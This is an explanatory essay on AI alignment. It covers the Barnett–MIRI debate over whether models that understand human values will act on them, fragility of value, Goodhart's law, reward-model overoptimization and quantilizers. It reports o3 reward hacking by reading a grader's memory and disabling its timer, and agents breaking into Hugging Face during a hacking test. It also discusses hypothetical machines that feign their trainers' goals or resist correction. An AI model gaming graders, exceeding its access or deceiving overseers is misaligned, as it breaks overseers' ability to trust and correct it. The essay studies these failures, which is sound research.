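Barnett quoted a 2016 paper by Nate Soares to show that MIRI had expected trouble with the function itself: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a talk the following year, Soares used the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty Soares named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then separated learning the right objective from connecting it to the machinery that pursues it, and said both were critical. Barnett read the story of the burning building the same way, saying that the man needed to convey all the judgements he would make himself, which his own brain already contained.

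Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they became superintelligent, too late for anyone to use the ability. Some evidence supports this guess. Yudkowsky had once praised another writer's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and one of his colleagues later acknowledged that neither of them had expected such good language models so early. Barnett thinks the complexity of value means that a machine must learn human values instead of having them written in by hand, but implies little else about how hard alignment is.

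### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought predicting what people approve of would be hard for a superintelligence. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because developers have no reliable way to give a machine any chosen preference, and complicated preferences are harder to give it than simple ones. In his view, a machine's ability to predict human values helps with this only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

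If training installed each bit of a goal correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would install a 1,000-bit goal without error about once in 23,000 attempts. It would install a 30-bit pointer to something the machine already knows without error 74 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't install goals bit by bit, but the example shows why Barnett's supporters cared so much about conditional complexity.

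One reader put their case in a single line of code, which tells the machine to call GPT and ask it what is good. Someone on MIRI's side replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and nobody thinks the telephone has made alignment easier. Several people objected to the comparison. A stranger on the phone is slow, knows nothing about the decision, and could not follow a superintelligence's plan even if there were time to explain it. A language model can be part of the machine, draw on everything the machine knows, and assess every plan. These advantages make the model a much better adviser. But the analogy still holds in one respect, because a machine with other goals can ignore a good adviser or describe its plans to the adviser dishonestly.

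Bensinger gave a reason to expect that a machine would understand human values without caring about them. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, he argued, but not against bad preferences. If a machine reasons badly about chemistry, its experiments fail, and the same flaw will probably make it bad at economics too. But a machine can be an excellent chemist while being indifferent to human welfare. Training for competence therefore teaches the machine about morality along the way, but its preferences have to be dealt with separately.

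A critic replied that the trainers decide which mistakes are penalized. If half the training examples reward decent conduct, an indecent machine loses reward just as an ignorant one does, and the corrections get finer as it improves. Bensinger responded by imagining a machine whose trainers want it to make as much diamond as possible. The machine wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to get the chance. It earns the same reward as a machine that wants diamonds for their own sake, so training cannot distinguish the two.

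He is right that rewards alone cannot separate the two. Which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, as it did when two concepts fitted the same photographs. Neither Bensinger nor his critic had measured that bias. Another participant asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not have some of its own. If nobody can say what evidence would distinguish these possibilities, confidence either way is premature. A more moderate defender of MIRI granted that current models care about their users' wishes in some sense, but he worried about whether they would still do so when they were far more powerful and ran for a long time.

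Soares objected to Barnett's standard for the function. A decent model can identify calling for help as the right response when a woman in labour is stuck in a car with a flat tyre. He thought the hard part was identifying concepts that remain good when something very powerful optimizes for them, and that no collection of answers to dilemmas contains that information. He did not think ordinary people could supply it directly either. He would rather point a machine at careful people than at a language model's imitation of them, because small flaws in the imitation could cause large differences in the outcome.

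Barnett had asked for something that people can do but models would not be able to do by about 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next models to think of an indirect answer, such as finding out what people would want if they knew more. He admitted that this only loosely tested the ability in question. The test is also very demanding, because hardly anybody gave that answer in 1990, so a model that failed could still be as good a judge as an ordinary person.

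### Two meanings of "human values"

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might behave, thought the two sides were partly talking past each other. Barnett and most of the commenters used "human values" for what people say when asked what they value or would do. MIRI used it for what people would conclude after much more knowledge, argument and reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can describe the ordinary kind, and so can a random passer-by. To describe the idealized kind, a machine would have to come up with new moral ideas, which Byrnes considered about as hard as original science. He was also not sure that the idealized kind was a coherent notion.

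Barnett accepted the distinction for a machine that would run the world unsupervised. But Yudkowsky had advised developers to start with machines that do limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Arbital had rated even this "insanely difficult", down from "impossibly difficult". A limited task requires a much smaller part of human values, and GPT-4 could already complete small tasks sensibly and ask about ambiguities.

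Part of this dispute is about what MIRI used to say, which old talks and papers can settle. The title of Bensinger's essay alone shows that MIRI was warning ten years before GPT-4 that a machine could know what people value and not care. Barnett is also right that MIRI's researchers described specifying human values as a serious difficulty in its own right, and doing so to the level of an ordinary person's judgement has proved easier than their stories suggest. Barnett did not think it mattered much who had been mistaken a decade earlier.

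The remaining questions are empirical, and nobody can settle them by studying an old talk. One is whether a learned value function stays accurate when a powerful system searches for the outcomes the function rates highest. The other is whether developers can make a system act on that function. GPT-4's sensible answers to familiar dilemmas are weak evidence on the first question and almost no evidence on the second.

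### Attaching motivation to a concept

In 2023 Byrnes described a way to turn a concept into a goal, which he called a plan for "mediocre" alignment. It assumes a machine that learns a model of the world and, separately, learns how much to value each of its thoughts. He compared the plan to a person hearing their greatest hero declare that the moon is wonderful. The person starts to collect moon-themed cards, perhaps volunteers as an astronaut, and strongly opposes any villain who wants to blow up the moon, because every thought that involves the moon has become more attractive.

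The developers would first let the machine learn until it had a concept of human flourishing, for example from videos in which people use the words. They would find the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept, give that pattern a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. In Byrnes's simplified picture, the value of a thought is a weighted average over its parts:

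value of a thought = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here each v is the value of a concept and each w is its share of the thought. If human flourishing has a value of 100 and everything else has a value of zero, a plan to recharge the machine's battery in order to help people might be 80 per cent about batteries and 20 per cent about flourishing, so it would score 20. Without the aim of helping people, the plan would score zero.

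The danger in this example is that the score depends on how strongly a plan brings the concept to mind, not on how much good the plan would do. A plan to cover cities with posters of thriving families might score higher than a plan to improve the sewers.

Byrnes thought the machine would not cheat by persuading itself that everyone was flourishing. It would use its present values to judge any plan to deceive itself, and the plan would fail by those values, just as taping a paper circle to the ceiling does nothing for someone who loves the moon. A commenter replied that people do this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil to make their muscles look bigger, and people who value harmony often just avoid arguments without resolving the underlying conflict. The commenter's point was that these people are motivated by a shallow version of what they value and succeed by that version's standard.

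Byrnes listed many other weaknesses:

- The pattern may stand for somebody saying "human flourishing" in a video. Developers would need good tools for inspecting the network to rule this out.
- A machine that places no value on anything else may neglect its battery. If it learns to value useful means such as charging, it may one day prefer them to the original goal.
- As the machine learns more, the concept may split into several that used to coincide, and nobody controls which one it keeps.
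- It may object if people change themselves so much that they no longer fit its idea of a human.
- Developers have to make the change after the machine has learned the concept but before it is able and willing to resist them.

He had no idea what coherent extrapolated volition would look like in practice, so he doubted that a machine could recognize it and did not choose it as the target. The drawback of helpfulness was that developers would have to catch the machine being sincerely helpful to find the right pattern, and sincere helpfulness looks the same from the outside as pretended helpfulness.

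Part of the plan is less speculative than it was in 2023. Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-4o's toxic persona, showed that researchers can find at least some concepts in a model and use them to change its behavior. But they were adjusting how a chatbot answers, which is much easier than giving a planning machine a lasting goal. Malice is also easier to recognize than flourishing. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a year-end review, Byrnes still counted the plan as one of his two "sketchy" ideas for a solution. The other is to work out how human social instincts produce concern for others and build something similar into the machine's rewards.

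### What models judge and what they do

Evidence from 2025 largely supports Barnett on ordinary moral judgement. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But the study measured how good the advice seemed, and a model trained on human approval should be good at giving advice that seems wise.

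In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared the moral verdicts of language models with those of people. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more inclined to favour doing nothing, and most tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model may advise someone against reporting a colleague, but also advise against keeping quiet if asked about that instead. A person who asks only once is unlikely to notice, but a machine that uses the model as its value function, and can choose how to describe its own plans, could get many of them approved by rewording them. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to remove them.

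The gap between understanding what users want and doing it is easiest to see in programming tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write fast numerical code. Instead, it searched the grading program's memory for the answer that the grader had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the timer. When METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour was what the user intended, it answered no every time.

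This refutes the idea that a machine clever enough to know what its users mean will therefore do it. It doesn't show that the model thought about the user's wishes while it was working, because a question can prompt a model to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't. Nor does it settle the argument between Bensinger and his critic. Developers train such models heavily on tasks that a program grades, and a model that fools the grader gets the reward. The critic could say that the model learned exactly what training rewarded, and that better graders would teach it something better. Bensinger could answer that the model's understanding of its users improved anyway, while its behavior followed what the grader rewarded.

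A more serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. If that is right, the agents were pursuing something connected with their score, and Hugging Face's interests did not stop them. They were neither hostile to the company nor confused about how to get in. That is close to Bensinger's genie, although knowing their motive does not tell us what they understood about OpenAI's wishes at the time.

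Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in the same month, when automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research) mitigated ten alignment failures in a study. Fairly ordinary engineering can evidently improve conduct, and models that understand what people want may speed up the work. But researchers can only work on failures that somebody has noticed and can measure. Bensinger's pi-loving machine makes diamonds for as long as it is in training, so they would have had no failure to work on.

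## What is lost when an incomplete goal is maximized

Suppose training works and a machine pursues the goal its developers gave it, but the goal leaves something out. How much people lose depends on what is missing and how hard the machine pursues the goal.

### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky argued in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

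In his best-known example, a mind shares nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. An observer who looked at any one moment would find nothing wrong, because the fault is that the moments are all the same. A classifier trained on single moments would therefore miss it.

Yudkowsky also imagined a mind that values human feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the reverse case, a machine makes real discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he said he didn't know whether this was possible.

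An intelligent machine has to explore in order to learn, but Yudkowsky argued that it would seek novelty only while exploring was useful. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts will try several, but once she is confident which one pays best, she has no reason to try the others. People, by contrast, want new songs even when they already know their favourite. Yudkowsky's argument seems right for a machine with no rivals and few surprises left, but in a world that kept changing, a machine would have to go on exploring for practical reasons.

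The thesis is narrower than its reputation, since Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but said explicitly that this isn't true of every value. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list, and thought people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few things. The 2009 essay gives the conclusion without trying to prove it. He wrote that the full defence relied on about three-quarters of his blog posts.

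### The telephone number

LessWrong's wiki explains fragility with the example of a telephone number. If you dial nine of ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to your friend.

The comparison with a telephone number makes the thesis easy to remember, but it assumes that errors in a goal are like errors in a telephone number. Telephone numbers are an extreme case because companies assign them more or less arbitrarily, so the owners of neighbouring numbers have nothing special in common. With a map reference, a walker who gets the last digit wrong ends up only a few metres away, while a mistake in the first digit may put her in another county.

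The phone number analogy also leaves out that callers who misdial can apologize and dial again. A commenter under *On the fragility of values*, a short forum post, pointed out that people copy long numbers reliably when they take one digit at a time and can ask for corrections. He concluded that the fragility comes from trying to load all of human value into a machine at once. That is a good reply as long as the machine still accepts corrections, but Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that doesn't.

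The post uses a toy model to distinguish leaving out a value from adding a small error. In the model, true utility is the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, so a world is only as good as its worst feature. If the programmers forget autonomy, the machine does nothing to raise it above zero, and true utility is zero even though the other 99 components are right. If they instead include all hundred but accidentally add an error term that is always between 0 and 1, the machine will give up true utility only when the error term rises by at least as much. The loss can therefore never exceed 1, which nobody would notice if typical utilities were in the thousands.

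So the error in the resulting function can be far out of proportion to the amount of code that is wrong or missing, and even a short omission can cause a huge one. Another commenter objected that the world may produce a lot of something without anyone maximizing it, as it does with carbon dioxide. The reply was that industry makes only a few of the possible molecules, so it would take some luck for an omitted good to be produced as a by-product.

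### Two goods and one budget

A smaller example shows where the losses come from. Let a be the amount of comfort in the world and b the amount of novelty. Together they can use up to 100 units of resources, so a + b ≤ 100. True utility is

U = ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b),

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. The first unit of comfort adds 0.69 to utility and the hundredth adds only 0.01. The world starts with 10 units of each, and 80 units of resources lie idle.

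| Outcome | a | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 4.80 |
| Machine maximizes U | 50 | 50 | 7.86 |
| Machine weights the logarithms 9 to 1 | 90.8 | 9.2 | 6.84 |
| Machine maximizes a but leaves b alone | 90 | 10 | 6.91 |
| Machine maximizes a | 100 | 0 | 4.62 |

A machine that maximizes only comfort leaves people worse off than if nobody had switched it on, but the damage comes late. If the machine uses the idle resources first, true utility rises from 4.80 to 6.91, and its developers have good reason to be pleased. It then takes the last 10 units of resources from novelty, which raises comfort's contribution to utility by 0.10 and lowers novelty's by 2.40.

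The misweighted machine keeps most of the benefit even though it gives comfort nine times the weight of novelty. As novelty gets scarce, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, so even a tenth of the weight is enough to protect some of it. The weights have to be wrong by a factor of about 84 before people end up worse off than at the start, and by a factor of 101 before the result is the same as leaving novelty out.

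The loss depends on several assumptions. The two goods compete for one budget, so the machine can increase comfort by taking from novelty. Comfort can't substitute for novelty, because extra units of comfort are soon worth very little. If true utility were a + b, a machine that maximized a would reach 100, the highest possible total, and leaving b out of its goal would do no harm. The machine also doesn't need novelty to produce comfort. If bored workers produced less comfort, it would keep some novelty to maintain their output. Finally, the machine keeps maximizing comfort until nothing is left for novelty, when stopping at 90 units would have been fine.

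Whether the result counts as "almost nothing of worth" depends on how we measure value, which the table can't settle. The final 4.62 is 59 per cent of the best possible 7.86. If we instead measure value by the product (1 + a)(1 + b), the best outcome is worth 2,601 and the machine's is worth 101, or about 4 per cent. Both measures rank every outcome in the same order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but they differ on gambles. Somebody who uses the product would give up the machine's outcome for a coin toss between the best outcome and nothing, while somebody who uses the logarithms would refuse. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also considers value as a product of factors, and anyone who finds that natural will find fragility easier to believe.

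### When omission is certain to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people always prefer more of each of the world's attributes, but every attribute uses up limited resources. The designers give the machine a goal that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine gets its score as close as it can to the highest attainable value.

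If the world settles down under a machine that maximizes an incomplete goal, every attribute the goal doesn't include ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources for something the goal does include, so the world would not yet have settled.

The minimum may be tolerable, however. In the example, a world with no novelty was only slightly worse than the start. To guarantee a disaster, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell needed two more conditions:

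- If the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every number u.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

If an attribute that the goal leaves out can fall far enough, maximizing the goal will eventually leave people at or below any level of utility we name, however low. This is true whatever search method the machine uses.

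The logarithms meet the first condition, and only the floor at zero prevents the second from holding too. If b stood for something like health, which can give way to illness, it could fall below zero. True utility would end at 0.02 if b fell to −0.99, and at −2.28 if b fell to −0.999. The plain sum a + b fails the first condition, because trading one good for the other can continue forever without making the state of the world impossible or worse.

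Maximizing an incomplete goal can do harm even when true utility is a sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content, where true utility is the total of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The resource limit applies to the sum of the squares of these four, so each further unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. The designers can easily measure revenue and, with some trouble, engagement, so they put these two into the goal. True utility rises, levels off, and then falls below where it began. The same thing happens with every other pair. The result depends on how much people gain for each unit of resources, which can shrink because they get tired of a good or because the good gets harder to produce.

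The theorem gives no date for "eventually", so I would put less weight on that word than it seems to deserve. The model also rules out any omitted attribute that returns at least as many resources as it uses, whereas real machines may need healthy and reasonably contented people for a long time. Simplifications like these are a good reason to ask, as *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) does, which models would be informative at all about the version of Goodhart's law in which people die out.

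Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two changes to the set-up help. One is to require the machine to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level. Any gain in its score is then a gain for people, as in the row of the table where b stays at 10. But it is hard to make a machine avoid side effects on a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other change is to let people revise the goal at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the machine may be wasteful, because the machine could destroy a great deal of one thing for a trivial gain in another before anyone reacts. The only safe choice then is to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing, the designers can choose the attributes that people currently care about most, let the machine spend a short while improving them, and then choose again. With both changes together, the process reaches the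 best possible state. But the designers have to know what people care about most at each moment, and the machine must not change the world faster than they can respond or interfere when they revise its goal.

### Two ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

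Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, some of whom can't play. Suppose that a proxy score is true quality plus random error, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. Then

average true quality at score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

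where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 6 has an average quality of 3. The coach should expect half of what the score promises, but a higher score still means a better option, so optimization never does harm.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Hard optimization takes the search beyond the range where anyone observed the correlation, and the relationship may be different there. Extra height helps ordinary athletes, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The molecular smiley face is a failure of this kind, because a smile is good evidence of happiness only among things that have faces.

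In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. For example, well-informed answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed. In adversarial Goodhart, the system manipulates the proxy, as a model did in METR's test when it searched the grader's memory for the answer.

### Thin and heavy tails

The reassuring result for the basketball coach depended on the bell curve, which has thin tails. A normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. A heavy-tailed variable produces extreme values far more often, because its tail probabilities shrink more slowly than any exponential. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ exceeds 5 once in 125 draws and 100 once in a million.

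If true quality follows the bell curve and the error has this heavy tail, an option that scores 100 gets almost all of its score from the error, and its quality is probably about average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result for a system that accepts only options above some threshold. When the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier, average quality falls back to where it started as the threshold rises. When the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality increases without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal can even be negatively correlated among the highest scores, so that higher-scoring options tend to be worse.

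Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in RLHF's penalty for moving far from the original model, which usually depends on the KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) is the new one. It is large when the new model often gives answers that the old one hardly ever gave.

If scores have heavy tails, a model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no penalty. Suppose it gives an answer with a score of a million once in every 100,000 replies, and otherwise behaves as before. That raises its average score by about 10. If scores have the 1/x³ tail, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. With a bell curve, it would be about five million, because the original model would essentially never produce such an answer.

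The measurements were fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of sampled token sequences with two reward models. Most of the score distributions were close to normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with very high scores. A model that used the best one in 1 per cent of its replies would raise its average score by less than 0.03, a tiny gain for a KL divergence of more than 13. But they warned that future rewards may have heavier tails. Money and online attention do, so a machine rewarded with profits or views could be in the bad case.

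The positive theorem also assumes that error and quality are independent, and they probably aren't. A machine that turns matter into smiley faces raises the error and destroys quality by the same action. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without that assumption.

### Images that satisfy a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune tried to maximize the confidence with which image-sorting networks assigned a label such as "school bus". They began with arbitrary images and repeatedly kept the changes that raised a network's confidence. This produced abstract patterns, such as yellow and black stripes for the school bus, and images that looked like television static. The networks often classified these images with more than 99 per cent confidence.

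The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is the closest thing to an experimental test of the smiley-face story, and its result was largely what Yudkowsky would have predicted. The network had learned features that distinguish photographs of buses from other photographs, and the search found a pattern that had those features but did not show a bus. Nguyen and colleagues then labelled such patterns as a separate class and retrained the networks. The search could soon fool the handwritten-digit network again, but the photograph network became much harder to fool.

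Later work supports Hibbard somewhat better. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on images slightly altered to mislead it, so that it had to ignore many fragile cues. When they maximized this classifier's score, the images became recognizable pictures of the intended class, such as dogs and birds. Better training can therefore make a learned concept more robust to maximization. However, a recognizable picture of a dog is still not a dog, and both experiments let the system search only over pixels.

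### How real reward models wear out

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy for human approval fails as a model is optimized harder against it. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold-standard model's scores.

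They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the start was close to

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly that usefulness declines. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, or the best of about 200 billion, the chosen answer is no better than a random one.

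Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They attributed most of the gold score's eventual decline to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone could never make the score fall. Larger reward models and more data postponed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Surprisingly, a larger language model didn't exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one did, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

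The experiment can't measure how far the gold standard differs from what people want, so it leaves out the problems that arise when raters reward flattery. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Later work has found the same general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods. The models exploited longer answers, among other things, but correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting a single bias redirects the optimization pressure.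 If so, a model that is no longer rewarded for flattery may learn some other way to please people.

Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback helps, but less each time. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers train a new reward model k times during optimization, the final score rises by βd ln k. Going from one reward model to two therefore gains as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows the decline, with diminishing gains.

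### Stopping short of the maximum

If most of the harm comes from the final stage of optimization, a machine could avoid most of it by optimizing less. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an example in which a model can give one of three answers to a question.

| Answer | Usual probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
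| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly scores the good answer above the mediocre one, and the trick is so rare that the proxy seems sound in ordinary use. Without optimization, the model's average quality is 0.74. The RLHF formula gives the average at each level of optimization pressure, β. Quality rises to 0.86 at β = 30, because the good answer displaces the mediocre one. It then falls to 0.78 at β = 100 and 0.55 at β = 200, and a full maximizer always chooses the trick.

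In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what a competent person might do, and ranks the options by proxy score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the options' usual probabilities. In the table, a quantilizer that uses the top half picks the trick one time in 25, and its average quality is 0.88. With the top tenth, average quality is 0.80. With the top 2 per cent, it always picks the trick.

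The design guarantees that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it usually is, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor either, even if nobody knows which options are harmful. For Hibbard's machine, the ordinary behaviour might be what human carers do to cheer people up. Carers tell jokes and make tea but never build molecular smiley faces, so a quantilizer wouldn't either.

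For the same reason, it would never cure a disease that no carer could cure. A smaller q brings more skill but weakens the guarantee in the same proportion. If ordinary behaviour includes a catastrophic act once in a million times, choosing from the top thousandth could raise that to once in a thousand. The risk compounds when choices are repeated. A machine that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps could make some complete plans ten billion times as likely as they are in ordinary behaviour.

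A penalty for straying from known behaviour is a softer version of the same idea and has similar limits. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had little effect beyond stopping the training early. At a given distance from the original model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they thought this might depend on the settings. They also noted that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL divergence only slightly.

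All of these methods need somebody to decide where to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on how far general-purpose AI should optimize. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak of their curves because they had the gold standard, but developers outside such an experiment have only more proxies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test the final system against fresh human judgements and deliberately difficult prompts. These tests will catch a decline that people can see, but if the model has been getting better at convincing people, their approval may still be rising after the true peak has passed.

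## How closely a machine's values must match ours

If developers can't tell where a machine should stop, they could try to give it values so close to people's that it doesn't need to stop. How close the values must be depends partly on how we measure the distance between two sets of values.

### Two ways to measure the distance

Let U(x) be the value of an outcome x by human standards, and V(x) the score the machine gives it. Suppose V never differs from U by more than ε, whatever the outcome. If m is the outcome the machine scores highest and h is the best outcome for people, then

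U(m) ≥ V(m) − ε ≥ V(h) − ε ≥ U(h) − 2ε.

People therefore lose at most 2ε when the machine gets its way, and a small error does only a small amount of harm.

Developers can't check every outcome, so they check a sample and estimate the average error in situations like the ones they sampled. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, each worth between 0 and 10 to people. The machine scores all of them correctly except for one worthless outcome, which it scores at 11. Its average error is about 0.00001, yet it chooses the worthless outcome because that has the highest score. Much of the argument over how closely values must match is about whether training keeps only the average error small or also the error on the outcome the machine chooses.

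### Drawing a face from memory

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thought it plausible that training would bring a machine's values very close to human ones. She objected to the usual illustrations of fragility. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom lacks a whole component of human values, so it is little evidence about a mind that has every component but gets each one slightly wrong.

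Grace wrote that one could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong. A program that has learned from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory may. Grace showed eight portraits from a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist. She said she hadn't picked out the best ones, but admitted that she had once seen a face made of neon green goo.

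In her view, leaving out boredom is also the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan in 2009 than it is now. She asked for an example of a slight error that would be catastrophic. A machine with a slightly different idea of justice, or one that cares a little too much about satisfaction and too little about joy, doesn't sound like a disaster. The worst she could think of was a machine that notices how often people do nothing, concludes that they like things as they are, and crushes every attempt at improvement.

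Yudkowsky and Soares have since conceded part of this. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that they don't consider the machine without a taste for novelty plausible. Their reasoning is that engineers who could install everything else could almost surely keep the machine from acting before they had finished. They keep the example to show that a machine can share most human desires and still produce a catastrophe.

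But learned systems can also drop a component. The game-playing program that ran past its coin had left the coin out of its goal, because in training the coin was always at the end of the level. Nearly every photograph of a face includes a nose, so a program trained on such photographs learns that faces have noses. Recordings of happy moments contain much less information about whether people would enjoy the same moment forever. Grace's comparison is therefore strongest for values that people show all the time in ordinary behaviour, and weaker for those that would matter only in a very strange future.

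She also said the distance could be almost any size if a machine, like Bensinger's pi-lover, only pretends to share its trainers' values. More data would not necessarily bring such a machine closer to human values.

### The typical face and the highest-scoring face

Soares replied that he would take notice when the image a program rated as most facelike looked human. This started a long argument among Grace's readers, because the website she used relies on two networks. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. Grace was talking about the generator's output, while Soares was asking which image the discriminator would rate highest.

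One of Grace's defenders pointed out that a generator asked for its most probable face will produce an ordinary one. A critic answered that the most probable thing and the best thing are different. Someone who wants a very good essay doesn't want the most probable one, and needs a judge that can recognize quality even in essays unlike any it has read. That judge must remain accurate even when something is searching for its mistakes, which is much harder than imitating typical essays. Networks have confidently labelled striped patterns as school buses, which is good evidence for the critic's view.

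Each description fits some AI systems. A language model that has only learned to predict text continues a passage much as its human sources would have, so the typical face is the right comparison. A system that writes a thousand plans and carries out the one a learned function scores highest is searching, so Soares's question applies to it. Training by reward is also a search, though a less thorough one.

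Many image generators compromise by staying close to typical images while a second network steers them towards what the user asked for. Grace's defender hoped that machines would plan in the same way, but he acknowledged that when researchers strengthen the steering in planning programs, the plans score higher and become less realistic. His critic thought the compromise worked for faces only because faces are so common in the training data, and predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish images if steered towards a face. That was a guess, but it is relevant because most really good futures would also look strange to us now, and a machine that stays close to the familiar may never reach them. People who only want a machine to run a hospital or design a bridge can accept this limit more easily than people who want it to shape the whole future.

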